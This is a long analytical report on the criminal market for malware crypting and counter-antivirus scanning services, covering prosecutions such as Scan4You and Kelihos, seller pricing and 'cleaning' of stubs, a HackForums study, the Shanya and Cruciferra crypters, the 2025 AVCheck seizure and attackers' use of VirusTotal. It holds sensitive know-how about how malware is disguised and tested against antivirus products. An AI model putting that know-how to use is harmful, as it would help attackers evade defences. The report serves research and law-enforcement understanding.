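On the charge of aiding and abetting, Diaz compared Scan4You with the business in *United States v. Zambrano* (1985), which sold blank plastic cards to middlemen. The cards later became counterfeit credit cards, which other people used for fraudulent purchases. The defendant argued that blank cards were legal, that he had neither embossed nor used them, and that he was far removed from the fraud.

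The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction because he knew people were using the cards unlawfully and kept supplying them. The judges also reasoned that nobody would have bought the cards except to use them unlawfully, so a jury could infer that he intended that use.

Diaz thought the evidence supported the same inference about Bondars. The comparison answers the argument about distance, because neither man had to meet the people who committed the fraud or the intrusion. It is weaker on demand, because the judges in *Zambrano* saw no lawful market for the cards, while private scans have at least some honest buyers. Diaz does not estimate how many Scan4You customers were honest, so the sales alone prove less than they did in *Zambrano*, and the inference also has to rest on the advertising, aliases and messages.

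The Fourth Circuit's opinion is unpublished, so lawyers can cite its reasoning, but later judges in the circuit don't have to follow it. Diaz also had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the government and ask whether a reasonable jury could have convicted. Another jury might acquit on similar evidence about a different scanner.

### Esteves and Koshkin

The British partner whose arrest Bondars and Martisevs discussed was probably Goncalo Esteves of Colchester. His website, reFUD.me, was one of the brands that resold Scan4You's results. According to the National Crime Agency's *Cyber criminal made thousands of pounds with product-testing site for hackers*, he also sold the crypters Cryptex Lite and Cryptex Reborn and provided technical support for them. He pleaded guilty to two computer misuse offences and one money laundering offence, and a London court sentenced him to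 two years in prison on 15 February 2018.

Enterprise Times (2018) reports that Esteves's two computer misuse charges came under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers making, adapting or supplying an article intended for use in computer crime. A seller can commit this offence by supplying the tool, even if no customer ever uses it, so prosecutors didn't have to connect Esteves with any particular intrusion. The offence carries at most two years in prison, compared with the 35 years Bondars faced. Because Esteves pleaded guilty, no jury considered whether his scanner had legitimate uses.

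Press accounts differ on the dates and size of his business. The Register's *Essex black hat behind Cryptex and reFUD gets two years behind bars* (2018) says reFUD.me ran from October 2011 to November 2015. SecurityWeek says the site was created in February 2015 and Cryptex began in October 2011, so The Register may have confused the two. The service claimed 1.2 million scans, which would be about 130,000 a month on SecurityWeek's dates. The Register puts his gains from Bitcoin at an estimated half a million pounds. Vice's *The Hacker Training Ground in Suburban Essex* reports that police told the court he had laundered just over £11,000.

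In a Connecticut case, prosecutors could connect the seller more directly to a particular customer and piece of malware. Oleg Koshkin ran crypting websites, including Crypt4U.com and fud.bz, that promised to make malware undetectable by nearly every major antivirus product. According to the official announcement, which Flashpoint reprints, he and his partners claimed that the service could be used for botnets (networks of infected computers), keyloggers and programs that steal passwords. Koshkin also worked with Peter Levashov, who operated the Kelihos botnet.

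A jury in Hartford convicted Koshkin on 15 June 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Convicted of Charges Relating to Kelihos Botnet* lists one count of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and abuse and one of aiding and abetting it, with a maximum of 15 years. He received four years that December. Pavel Tsurkan, an Estonian, pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting unauthorized access through his role in a crypting service for Kelihos, according to the department's *Citizen of Estonia Admits Operating "Crypting" Service to Conceal Kelihos Botnet*.

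Koshkin's sentence was less than a third of Bondars's, although Koshkin disguised malware and worked with a botnet's operator, while Bondars sold scan results to people he said he had never contacted. Part of the gap is due to the charges, because Koshkin's two counts didn't include conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years and accounts for the whole difference between the two maximum penalties. The loss finding may explain more of it. When O'Grady sentenced Bondars, a senior Justice Department official said the department made "no distinction" between such service providers and the hackers they assist, but the law does distinguish them, because prosecutors must prove that the provider intended to help.

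### What remains unsettled for testers and toolmakers

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission. These testers may need to know whether a client's antivirus product will detect their tools, and they have good reason not to share the files, which can contain details of the client's network. A tester who stays within the agreement has the client's authorization, so the tester doesn't commit an unauthorized intrusion and the seller of the scan doesn't aid one. The seller's legal position is less clear when testers and criminals buy the same scans.

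None of these cases sets a proportion of criminal customers at which a seller becomes liable. Under the reasoning in *Zambrano*, a seller whose product has almost no lawful buyers clearly risks liability. If half the buyers are lawful, a jury can infer much less from the sales, and prosecutors need other evidence of intent. British law can be stricter. Section 3A also covers anyone who supplies an article believing it is likely to be used to commit a computer crime, even if the supplier would prefer it wasn't. A seller who knows that many customers are criminals might therefore be guilty in Britain on evidence that wouldn't be enough in the United States.

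The cases also don't establish what a seller must do on learning that a customer is a criminal. Bondars carried on after reading about his service's reputation, and Zambrano kept supplying cards after learning of the fraud. A seller who closed the customer's account would have a stronger defence, but an anonymous service may not know which account to close, and a customer can easily open another. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Diaz didn't need that doctrine because the messages showed what Bondars knew, so the opinion gives little guidance on sellers who avoid finding out who their customers are.

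Crypters raise a similar problem, because honest companies also scramble their programs to prevent copying. Koshkin's websites advertised the service for malware, which was evidence of his intent. Prosecutors would have far less evidence against a seller who offered much the same software as copy protection and refused customers who asked about evading antivirus.

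## Crypter services: what they sell and how they compete

Customers of a crypter service pay mostly to have the disguise on their malware replaced, because each disguise stops working once antivirus vendors recognise it. In December 2009 a member of a Russian hacking forum wanted to hire someone to crypt software "every day, sometimes even a couple of times a day". The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023), which found the post, describes crypting as so laborious that most serious criminals pay a handful of trusted outsiders to do it.

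### Single files, subscriptions and "cleaning"

The Australian Signals Directorate describes three common ways to buy crypting: a one-time fee for a single file, a subscription, and custom work for a particular client. According to its 2026 advisory, the cheapest automated crypt costs US$25, while complicated disguises and fast service cost thousands of dollars. Sellers often promise to crypt a file again once antivirus products detect it.

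Recorded Future's *Malware Crypting Services and the Threat Actors Who Sell Them* surveys 24 sellers, with an analysis cutoff of May 2026. These are some of the offers it lists:

| What the customer gets | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| One crypted file | $30 |
| 50 files with personalised encryption | $700 |
| 40 crypted files a day for a month | $1,150 |
| A stub shared by up to five customers, repaired within 24 to 48 hours | $2,500 a month |
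| A private stub, repaired within 24 hours | $6,000 a month |
| Two stubs at a time, repaired almost at once, plus extras | $20,000 |

Crypting is very cheap in volume. Forty files a day for a month is about 1,200 files, at less than a dollar each. Customers on the expensive plans pay instead for a stub that few other people use and a quick repair when it fails.

When a customer reports that a product has detected the file, the seller changes the disguise and crypts the malware again, which sellers call "cleaning". Suppose, as a made-up example, that each version stays undetected for three days. A customer who then waits 48 hours for a replacement has a usable file 60% of the time, or 72 hours out of every 120. With a 24-hour wait the share rises to 75%, and with a four-hour wait to about 95%. A criminal who sends malware continuously might therefore pay several times more for faster cleaning.

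VIP Crypt, a long-running service, tries to spare customers the wait for a new copy after a detection. Its seller says it re-encrypts each subscriber's file every ten minutes, whether or not the last copy has been detected, for $500 a week. This helps against signatures that match one particular file, but less against an antivirus vendor that has learned to recognise the stub, which the seller still has to rewrite.

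Intel 471's *A Briefing on Malware Crypting Services* (2024) counted more than 100 free crypters on the software-sharing site GitHub in July 2024. Antivirus vendors can download them too, and probably recognise many of them, but sellers can still charge for free crypters if they keep them working. A Ukrainian seller known as memory_lost charged $100 a file until police arrested him in June 2024, although customers had complained publicly that his service ran on freely available crypters. Intel 471 thinks he probably modified them to keep them working.

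### Scan results, references and complaints

A buyer can't judge a crypted file by looking at it, and checking it on VirusTotal would share it with antivirus vendors. Crypter services therefore often attach the results of a counter-antivirus (CAV) scan. According to the Australian advisory, this is meant to reassure customers who have no other way to test the file. Recorded Future says sellers use KleenScan most. A scan report is decent but limited evidence, because a suspicious customer can pay a CAV service a small sum to repeat the scan.

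Sellers still choose which scanner to use, when to scan and which malware to test. When VIP Crypt announced a new version in June 2023, its seller published results for Remcos, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. Before crypting, 18 of 25 engines on one scanning site and 11 of 21 on another flagged the file. Afterwards, the counts were 0 of 25 and 1 of 21. By showing only the first site's results, the seller could have called the file fully undetected (FUD). The seller of another crypter, Rust Crypt, claimed in an advertisement that the file was FUD when scanned without being run, but acknowledged that 4 of 21 products detected it once it ran. Intel 471 observes that sellers use the term freely to attract customers, even when it isn't accurate.

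Buyers also look at reputation. Malware makers recommend particular crypters to their own customers, as the sellers of the RedLine password stealer did with Cryptor.biz. These recommendations may be worth less than they seem, because Recorded Future says crypter sellers often enter such partnerships for marketing and kickbacks. Intel 471 saw sellers post negative comments about competitors and advertise one service under several names. Two sellers in Recorded Future's survey, ImComplexed and mila.laktina, have the same prices and cleaning times up to the $20,000 package. They could be one business, or one seller may have copied the other's list.

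Forums also offer a form of arbitration to customers who feel cheated. One buyer said he had paid $6,119 for a month of malware and crypting, then waited three weeks for the seller to set it up. He got half his money back after removing posts that the seller called false. Another buyer paid ImComplexed $6,000 for a crypter advertised as "100% FUD" and $2,500 for a certificate for signing his programs, and complained that the certificate was unusable. As Recorded Future summarises them, both complaints concern delivery and support more than detection.

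KrebsOnSecurity writes that most crypter sellers soon go out of business, and Intel 471 found that only a few of the dozens it had seen over the years were still operating. Recorded Future infers from this turnover that the 24 sellers on its list are probably competent, because bad ones don't last. That argument works for VIP Crypt, whose seller has been active since 2011, but it is weak for the several services on the list that opened between late 2025 and February 2026, because they had had little time to fail.

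Outsiders can only estimate what these sellers earn. Recorded Future puts proceeds at about $83,000 over 15 years for VIP Crypt's seller, $166,878 over six years for ImComplexed, and $3.6 million over five years for o1oo1. The last of these rents out a crypter called ASMCrypt for $3,000 a month and also sells malware. A single customer on ImComplexed's $2,500-a-month plan would pay $166,878 in about five and a half years. Intel 471 links ImComplexed to customers from Conti, Hive and other ransomware groups, so the estimate for that service is probably far too low and may cover only payments that analysts could trace.

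### Thirteen years of threads on HackForums

de la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo (2024), in *Understanding Crypter-as-a-Service in a popular underground marketplace*, measured one part of this market directly. HackForums is a large English-language forum on the open web with a marketplace section for crypters. In April 2023 the two researchers logged in by hand, then ran a program that copied every thread in the section. They collected 1,492 threads and 128,384 comments from 13 years.

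Their count of people is less certain. The extended version of the study gives 382 thread authors and 17,751 users in its text, but 279 and 15,745 in its table. The shorter workshop version by de la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo uses the lower figures to describe the data. The table also shows that only 71 people started more than one thread. That would mean they started about 1,284 of the 1,492 threads, or 18 each, which neither version discusses. Either a small group dominated the section, or the table leaves some authors out.

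The study doesn't give the number of distinct crypters on sale. It classed 371 threads, about a quarter, as requests rather than offers because they contained words such as "need", "help" or "buy". The remaining 1,121 threads include duplicates and resellers' copies. The sorting is also rough, since an advertisement urging readers to buy could count as a request.

The researchers read the 100 most-viewed threads by hand because many sellers put their terms in images that software misread. Thirteen users had each started two to four of these threads. One of them had advertised the same crypter twice and looked like a reseller. The sellers behaved much like ordinary software companies, with free trials, round-the-clock support and leaflets. Many added a disclaimer forbidding illegal use.

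Only 15 of the 100 threads had any activity from 2020 onwards, and the study compares their prices. Crypting a single file cost $20 or $25. A month with a standard stub, which many customers share, usually cost $25 to $60, and a private stub cost up to ten times as much. Several sellers offered lifetime access. ByteCrypter, whose thread was the most viewed of the 15, charged $35 for three months or $60 for life. A seller who charges once but owes updates indefinitely has to keep finding new customers to pay for the work, which may be one reason so many of these businesses close.

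The researchers then mapped who had started or commented on each of the 100 threads. The map looked much the same throughout, with no clusters of users who kept to certain products, which suggests that the trade had no specialist niches. More than 98% of users in the section only commented, and nearly two-thirds commented on a single thread. Reputation elsewhere on the forum mattered little in the crypter section. The member with the highest reputation score, 6,596, had made three comments there and received none, while the seller who received the most comments, 4,543, had a score of 1,388.

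The study also calculated eigenvector centrality, which rates a point on the map highly if it is connected to other highly rated points. ByteCrypter came first with 0.396 and FLOW CRYPTER second with 0.382, well ahead of the third at 0.226. The study concludes that police could usefully concentrate on a few people, because there are few active sellers. However, comments don't measure sales, and a thread full of angry customers would look as central as one full of satisfied customers.

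### What one open forum leaves out

Ranking threads by total views favours old ones, so the top 100 reflects the forum's busy early years more than the present trade. Activity on HackForums dropped sharply in 2011, after hackers leaked its members' details, and never recovered. The trade did not necessarily shrink with it. Intel 471 found no fall in the volume of new offers in 2024, and the sellers it describes on more restricted forums charged $500 a week or $5,000 a month, far more than any price in the HackForums table.

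Crypters are sold for Android as well as Windows. *Deep Dive into an Obfuscation-as-a-Service for Android Malware* (Paquet-Clouston, Sembera and colleagues, 2020) examined an automated service that disguised Android apps for $20 each or $850 a month, and found six competitors. The service and one of the competitors had even advertised on HackForums. This contradicts the extended version, which reports only products for Windows and suggests that criminals who target Android phones don't need crypters, because few phones run antivirus software. The workshop version drops this argument and acknowledges that Android crypters exist.

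### Shanya and the ransomware gangs

Security companies have since documented services whose customers do far more damage than the typical HackForums buyer. One is Shanya, which appeared on underground forums near the end of 2024 as VX Crypt. In a Russian-language advertisement, the seller promised each customer a "(relatively) unique" stub with its own encryption and claimed that some malware could run undetected for a long time.

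In *Inside Shanya, a packer-as-a-service fueling modern attacks*, the British security company Sophos connects files from real attacks to this advertisement. Some early samples still contained the program name "shanya_crypter.exe", and others used misspelled forms of "Shanya" in their internal names. The seller's Telegram contact address also included the word, and the advertised features matched what the samples did. Sophos thinks it very unlikely that two such similar products would share the name. The matching features also count against the possibility that a competitor planted the name in a few files.

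Ransomware gangs used Shanya mainly to protect an "EDR killer", a program that tries to shut down a company's security software before the gang locks its files. The crypter only has to hide the killer until it has disabled the products that would catch the rest of the attack. Sophos first saw Shanya used this way in a Medusa ransomware attack in late April 2025. After that, Akira used it most often, and Qilin and Crytox used it too. Other customers used Shanya to deliver password stealers such as Lumma and StealC. In September 2025, a campaign that imitated Booking.com used it to install CastleRAT, a remote-control program, in hotels.

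Sophos' figures on where the Shanya crypter turned up include computers that probably belonged to people testing it, as well as Sophos customers' machines. Some of those testers had evidently run their files alongside a Sophos product that still reported to Sophos, which is the kind of exposure people pay CAV services to avoid.

Shanya partly replaced an older service, HeartCrypt. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *HeartCrypt* (2026), customers sent their malware by private message and the operator returned a disguised copy. Sophos suspected fairly early that HeartCrypt was a service because the attacks targeted different countries and reached victims by different routes, as one would expect from unrelated gangs that had bought the same crypter.

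### Cruciferra

Cruciferra went on sale in the autumn of 2025. Proofpoint's *Unpacking “Cruciferra”*, from July 2026, gives prices of $450 to $2,000 a month, with more features at the higher tiers. Recorded Future also lists a shared version at $145 a month. The prices may have changed between the two reports, or the reports may cover different products, since Proofpoint says the name covers several crypters sold together.

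Proofpoint saw dozens of campaigns by unrelated groups, each with several hundred to several thousand emails. The emails delivered common remote-control programs and password stealers, including AsyncRAT, XWorm, Remcos and Agent Tesla. Financial companies made up 34% of the targets, healthcare 25% and government 10%, although Proofpoint considers the targeting opportunistic. One group emailed hotels about bed bugs. A Chinese-speaking group that Proofpoint calls TA4922 posed as India's tax authority in four smaller campaigns between late April and early June 2026, each with at most 250 emails.

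To vary its output, the crypter Cruciferra uses more than 90 encryption routines, apparently assembled at random from parts of established ones. It also checks for analysts' test machines before it releases the malware, and tries to shut down security products. Proofpoint can still track it from one file to the next, partly because the seller's software fills in each file's copyright and product details with random words in a fixed format, such as "2026 Colpoplastric Semipreactical Group". Proofpoint uses this pattern, along with signatures and other traits, to find new Cruciferra files on VirusTotal. Its finding that new samples appeared every few minutes in July 2026 is based on the files' internal timestamps, which a seller can forge, though Proofpoint has no reason to think this one did.

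### Testing "fully undetected"

Two research groups have scanned files on VirusTotal before and after crypting them and counted the flags. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues bought a three-app bundle from the Android service for $50, then also submitted a harmless app that only displayed "Hello World". De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo ran two Windows programs through a copy of ByteCrypter.

| File | Crypter | Flags before | Flags after |
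|---|---|---|---|
| App that locks a phone | Android service | 27 of 65 | 16 of 65 |
| App that steals text messages | Android service | 29 of 65 | 13 of 65 |
| Adware | Android service | 1 of 65 | 10 of 65 |
| "Hello World" app | Android service | 0 | 8 of 65 |
| Cryptocurrency miner | ByteCrypter | 22 of 68 | 36 of 66 |
| Windows Calculator | ByteCrypter | 0 | 54 of 71 |

None of the six came out fully undetected. The Android service roughly halved the flags on the two plainly malicious apps, which could be worth $20 to a criminal, but it increased the flags on the adware. The "Hello World" result explains the increase, because that app contained nothing to detect and the eight engines that flagged it were reacting to the disguise. If the same eight also flagged the disguise around the phone locker, the service caused half of that app's 16 remaining flags.

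The ByteCrypter results look much worse for the seller. Only three engines that had flagged the original miner missed the crypted copy, while many more flagged only the crypted copy. But the researchers had a June 2022 build that antivirus vendors already recognised, not the current version, which the seller claimed was undetected. Their test therefore shows how the crypter performs once a customer stops getting updates. The crypted calculator drew more flags than the crypted miner, so engines don't respond to the stub alone.

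Neither test disproves the claims of a seller who supplies a fresh stub and a clean CAV scan on the same day. Security vendors' reports can't do so either, because they cover only the files the vendors found. This applies to Sophos, which has three named detections for Shanya, and to Proofpoint, which can identify Cruciferra files. The 3,057 apps that Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced to the Android service had an average of 18 flags each, and none had fewer than eight. However, the sample included only apps that somebody had uploaded to VirusTotal, and an app that aroused no suspicion was less likely to be uploaded.

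None of these studies measured how long a crypted file stays undetected, which is even harder to establish. Sellers' claims run from "very long" to several weeks. A cleaning time of 24 hours is a measure of how quickly the seller repairs a stub, not how often it needs repair. The ByteCrypter test indicates only that a build can be nearly useless within a couple of years. To measure the lifetime, a researcher would have to buy fresh files and rescan them every few hours. Using VirusTotal would distort the result because it would alert the vendors whose reaction the researcher wants to time. A private scanner would avoid that, but vendors would have no chance to discover a file that never leaves the laboratory, so it would probably stay undetected longer than one in a real campaign.

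### One stub, many customers

Sharing a stub is cheap but risky, because an antivirus vendor that learns to recognise it can detect every customer's malware at once. Suppose each customer has a 5% chance per day of exposing the stub. A private stub then lasts 20 days on average. If five customers share it, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23% a day, and the average life falls to 4.4 days. In practice, the risk varies by customer. One who emails thousands of strangers is much more likely to expose the stub than one who attacks a single company, and that exposure can make both customers' malware detectable.

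Shared stubs can still earn sellers more than private ones. At ImComplexed's prices, five customers paying $2,500 each bring in $12,500 a month from one stub, more than twice the $6,000 that a private customer pays. The seller has to replace a shared stub more often, but can spread that work over five subscriptions.

The Android service made the mistake of storing the hidden part of each disguised app in a file with the same name, in the same folder. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues searched VirusTotal for that file name in June and October 2020 and found the 3,057 apps. They sorted the apps by leftover text and structure into seven main groups, the largest with 1,697 apps, and concluded that the service probably had fewer than ten customers. Flag counts differed between the groups, so the customers' own malware still affected detection. The researchers used the price list to estimate that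 these apps had earned the seller about $22,490, with a possible range from $5,100 to $61,060.

A private stub reduces this danger but does not remove it. Shanya promised each customer a different stub, and Cruciferra varies its encryption between sets of samples. In both cases, though, one seller's software produced all the versions and left patterns that analysts could recognise.

A crypter's wrapper doesn't identify the customer, because several groups can use the same service. In March 2020 Vit Sembera of Trend Micro analysed what he and his colleagues took to be an app from Geost, a gang that robbed Android users' bank accounts. Much of what he analysed turned out to be the crypting service's work, with the Geost app hidden inside. Klimentiy Galkin of the Russian company Positive Technologies traced use of another subscription service, Crypters And Tools, to at least three separate groups.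 An analyst who attributed every file with that wrapper to one gang would have mistaken the three groups for one.

A crypter seller's records can reveal more about its customers than the files it produces. Cyber Security News reports that researchers at Ctrl-Alt-Intel recovered the server infrastructure of FUD Crypt, which charged $800 to $2,000 a month. They found 200 registered users but only 334 finished files, fewer than two per user. Many of the users in the seller's records had probably never bought anything.

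## AVCheck: the 2025 seizure and police action against customers

AVCheck sold counter-antivirus (CAV) scans for more than a decade. Police say it was connected to crypting services, including Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru, so customers could pay related sellers to disguise malware and to test the disguise. On 27 May 2025, Dutch, Finnish and American authorities took the sites offline. They also tried to scare off AVCheck's customers, which authorities had not visibly done in the Scan4You case.

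### Four domains and a server

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* announced the seizure of four domains and the server behind them but did not name the sites. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, citing the warrant applications, lists them as AVCheck.net, Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru. The journalist Cimpanu (2025), in *Law enforcement take down AVCheck*, adds a fifth, Getcrypt.shop. Police in another country may have seized Getcrypt.shop, since the American warrants did not necessarily cover every site.

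The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in 2024 against services criminals use to get malware into victims' networks. It was the fourth major action against malware in about a week, according to CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025). The earlier ones included actions against the Lumma password stealer and the DanaBot malware service. Suspects in the Endgame campaign commonly used services such as AVCheck, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, so police had a reason to pursue one.

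AVCheck worked much like Scan4You, but ran its antivirus engines in isolated cloud environments. Cimpanu doesn't mention any leak like the address checks that let Trend Micro watch Scan4You.

### What investigators alleged

Most public information about AVCheck's customers comes from an affidavit, a sworn statement that investigators give a judge to obtain a warrant. Prosecutors filed the warrant applications on 15 May, and the court unsealed them two weeks later. A judge can grant a warrant on probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and usually hears only the government's side. The affidavit's claims are therefore allegations, and apparently no trial has tested them.

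Investigators made undercover purchases from the sites and concluded that the services were designed for cybercrime. *Operation Endgame*, from heise online, describes the purchases as test subscriptions. A purchase is good evidence of what a seller offers and promises, but it doesn't show what other customers did with the service.

The connection to the crypting sites could matter more in court. Bondars could argue that private scans have honest uses, but someone who also sells a service that hides malware has a harder time claiming an honest purpose. Dutch police call Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru AVCheck's "related services", American prosecutors call the whole group a syndicate, and Cimpanu writes that AVCheck's administrators also managed crypting sites. None of them gives evidence of common ownership.

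The most specific allegation about ransomware is the FBI's claim, in court filings quoted by The Record, that the criminals behind Ryuk used Cryptor.biz to develop and deploy it. The FBI also linked one person involved in Ryuk's development to accounts at several CAV and crypting services, but the quoted passage doesn't name AVCheck among them.

The FBI associated Cryptor.biz with at least 37 other investigations across 29 of its field offices. Such a wide reach is believable because the sellers of the RedLine password stealer recommended the service to their customers. But "associated" could mean that a suspect crypted hundreds of files there or only had an account.

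The public evidence about AVCheck is vaguer. The U.S. Department of Justice says investigators reviewed email addresses and other data connecting "the services" to known ransomware groups, with victims in the Houston area and elsewhere. If a ransomware suspect's address was registered at AVCheck, the suspect probably used it. To show that the scans helped in an attack, prosecutors would also need to know which files the suspect tested and what happened to them afterwards. The evidence about Scan4You and the Target breach had the same gap.

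### The login page and the customer records

Dutch police created a fake AVCheck login page to "confront, warn, and deter users". Accounts differ on when it appeared. Cimpanu reports that police ran it before the takedown and collected data on people who used it. SecurityWeek's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* says the authorities set it up when they seized the site. The Dutch statement gives no date and doesn't mention collecting data.

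The order of events affects what the page could achieve. Before the seizure, unsuspecting customers would have entered their real usernames and passwords, and police would have learned which accounts were active. Once the seizure was public, the page could still warn people, but some visitors would have been journalists and security researchers. Police haven't published how many people saw it.

SecurityWeek also reports that the authorities seized AVCheck's database, and that email addresses in it linked the service to ransomware groups. Investigators must have had at least some of that evidence before the seizure, because the affidavit already described such addresses when prosecutors filed the applications 12 days earlier. Dutch police say the investigation had produced key evidence on administrators and users "in recent years". Investigators may have copied the database before the seizure,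 or found the addresses in suspects' email accounts. Neither the Dutch nor the American statement mentions a database, though the seized server could well have held one.

Even a complete customer database may identify few people, because careful customers could have registered with throwaway addresses and paid in ways that are hard to trace. The records are more useful against customers who reused an address police knew from another case, and the affidavit suggests that some did.

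The police also worked with antivirus companies through Project Melissa, which a Dutch Senate document describes as a public-private partnership against ransomware. Dutch police say they turned to the project's antivirus members because CAV services abuse legal antivirus software, but they don't say what the companies contributed. Vendors could cancel the licences a scanner uses, or look for its computers in their own records, as Trend Micro did. Either measure could also work against AVCheck's competitors, whereas seizing a domain affects only one service.

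### Interviews in 2017 and an arrest in Ukraine

Police had already targeted customers of a CAV service and a crypter service in June 2017, in an operation coordinated by Europol, the European Union's police agency. They arrested six suspects and interviewed 36.

An interview is probably more frightening than a web page, because the customer learns that police know who they are. It also takes police far more work. Scan4You reportedly had more than 30,000 customers, so an operation that reaches 42 people would reach only a small fraction of a service that size. Police can interview only people they have identified and can reach, who are probably more often careless beginners than professionals in countries that don't cooperate. Beginners may also be the easiest to deter. The numbers of arrests and interviews don't show whether any of these people stopped.

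In June 2024 Ukrainian police instead arrested a developer, the crypter seller known as memory_lost, and accused him of serving ransomware groups. An arrest like this leaves customers with nobody to repair their stubs. However, he apparently relied on free crypters, so his customers may have found another seller easily.

AVCheck was easier for customers to replace because its competitors could run many of the same commercial engines. A customer could upload a file elsewhere and get similar results that day. The authorities didn't announce the arrest of any administrator with the seizure. The administrators told customers on Telegram that the services were down "due to unforeseen circumstances".

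### The arrest at Schiphol

On 11 January 2026, Dutch border police arrested a 33-year-old Dutchman at Schiphol airport. Prosecutors suspect him and two of his companies of helping criminals test whether antivirus programs could detect their malware, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Man (33) op Schiphol aangehouden in onderzoek naar cybercriminaliteit*. Investigators had found that he had removed himself from the Dutch population register and moved to the United Arab Emirates, and he was already on an international wanted list. The authorities seized data storage devices from him.

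Prosecutors said that information from the May 2025 operation led to a separate investigation of the arrested man and his companies in Amsterdam. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* calls him the suspected operator of AVCheck, but prosecutors did not. Security.NL's *Nederlander aangehouden wegens scandienst voor malware-ontwikkelaars* also treats the two investigations as separate. He may have run a different scanner, or he may have had a role in AVCheck that prosecutors chose to pursue separately. The prosecutors' wording fits a different scanner somewhat better, because they refer to the service he offered without calling it AVCheck.

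No further step in his case appears to have become public by early October 2026. No charges against AVCheck's administrators or customers appear to have become public either, more than 16 months after the seizure. Prosecutors can keep charges sealed while they look for a suspect, so the investigation may still be open.

### Where AVCheck's customers could go

Soon after the seizure, the Canadian security company eSentire reported that criminals were moving to other scanners. eSentire's *Operation Endgame Disrupts AVCheck, Forces Threat Actors to Seek Alternatives* lists five, including KleenScan, AVScanner and RedCheck. The Hacker News (2025) lists the same five.

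On 14 May 2025, 13 days before the AVCheck seizure, a user named "kleenscan" advertised KleenScan on a hacking forum. eSentire also found a crypter seller displaying a KleenScan result in which 1 of 40 engines had detected the file. These examples show that criminals had an alternative to AVCheck, but not how many switched to it. A criminal seen using KleenScan in June 2025 may have already been using it before the seizure.

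The alternatives lasted. In Recorded Future's survey, which ran to May 2026, KleenScan was the scanner that crypter sellers used most.

No published measurement shows whether total CAV scanning fell after AVCheck closed. eSentire doesn't give the number of scans or customers at any of the five services, before or after the seizure. Trend Micro could count some address checks when Scan4You closed in 2017, but that count left out file scans. For AVCheck, a researcher could compare how often crypter advertisements cited each scanner before and after May 2025. That would measure the choices of sellers, who need scan results to show buyers, but would miss customers who test their own malware and never mention it.

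### What a seizure can achieve

The best argument for seizing AVCheck is that it gave police information they could use even if every customer moved to another scanner. The Schiphol arrest supports this, because prosecutors say it resulted from the AVCheck investigation. A customer list could also help in later ransomware cases if police find a listed address on a suspect's computer. So far, though, only one arrest and no convictions are publicly known.

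A seizure may also make customers distrust the scanners that remain. After AVCheck, a customer has to consider that police may have been buying subscriptions, collecting logins or reading the records for years. Lumma offers an early comparison. Police seized almost three-quarters of its infrastructure on 21 May 2025, and its developers soon began restoring it. Cimpanu, writing on 2 June, cites researchers at the security company Check Point who said customers weren't hurrying back because the service's reputation had suffered. But twelve days is too short to show lasting distrust, and AVCheck's customers could choose a competitor that police hadn't acted against.

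There is little sign that costs rose after the seizure. The cheapest automated crypt in the Australian advisory of September 2026 costs about what HackForums sellers charged before it. These prices are for crypting rather than scanning, and they come from different sellers, so scans may still have become more expensive. But if testing had become much harder, crypter sellers would have had more work for each file they promised was undetected, and their prices should have risen.

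Criminals may also have lost less than they thought, because AVCheck's results may not have been a reliable guide to detection elsewhere. According to a Canadian security company quoted by The Hacker News, the developers of one crypter used AVCheck results to advertise it as fully undetected (FUD), while several products on VirusTotal detected it. Differences in engines or timing could explain the gap, but a customer who relied on AVCheck alone could have released malware that some victims' products would catch.

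Experienced criminals can replace a scanner most easily because they are likely to know of other services. A beginner who knew only AVCheck might give up, or might test malware in a way that exposes the file to an antivirus vendor. Seizures could therefore reduce careless attacks but do little to stop the ransomware groups that prosecutors emphasised.

Scanning also helps with only part of a ransomware attack. An analysis made possible by Project Melissa, cited in the Eerste Kamer document, found that criminals still most often got into networks through software vulnerabilities and hijacked accounts. A CAV service doesn't help them find an unpatched server or steal a password, though they may need undetected malware once they are inside.

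Attackers can also make malware look safe by disguising it as legitimate software. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) announced a legal case against a service that had helped criminals do this since it began in May 2025, the month AVCheck closed. The timing doesn't show that AVCheck's customers moved to the new service. It sold a different kind of help, because malware that passes as trusted software may avoid warnings that could still appear after a clean antivirus scan.

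## VirusTotal: testing malware on a scanner that shares samples

Some attackers test their malware on VirusTotal even though the site shares samples with antivirus companies. Researchers have used records of such uploads to watch malware change from one version to the next.

The Spanish company Hispasec Sistemas launched VirusTotal in 2004, and Google bought the service in 2012. VirusTotal says the original idea was to give users scan results in exchange for new malware samples. A malware author who uploads a file gets the same report as an office worker checking a suspicious attachment.

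### Who can see an upload

VirusTotal sends malware to the laboratories that failed to detect it. Under an older version of its policy, it didn't do this for a file that no scanner detected, but the file still went into a store that paying customers could search. An attacker's failed versions may therefore be shared more widely than the version that finally passes. A failed version can still expose the final one if the two are similar enough for one signature to match both.

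Customers can also search by when and where a file was submitted. A €600 licence let the security company SafeBreach search by these details and by file name, type and content. VirusTotal describes an investigation in which the security company Acronis searched for files from Colombia that contained legal terms, and used them to map a campaign against Colombian users.

VirusTotal knows more about its users than its customers do. According to its *Privacy Policy*, it collects the name, email address and username of anyone who registers, and information about how all visitors use the site.

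### Why attackers test there anyway

VirusTotal is free and easy to automate. Wazuh's *About VirusTotal*, an older software manual, says the free programming interface is limited to four requests a minute. Abrams (2018), in *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths*, thought that was probably more than enough for most users. But price can't be the main reason attackers use VirusTotal, since Scan4You charged only 15 cents a scan. Some attackers may also distrust counter-antivirus (CAV) services, especially since the AVCheck seizure.

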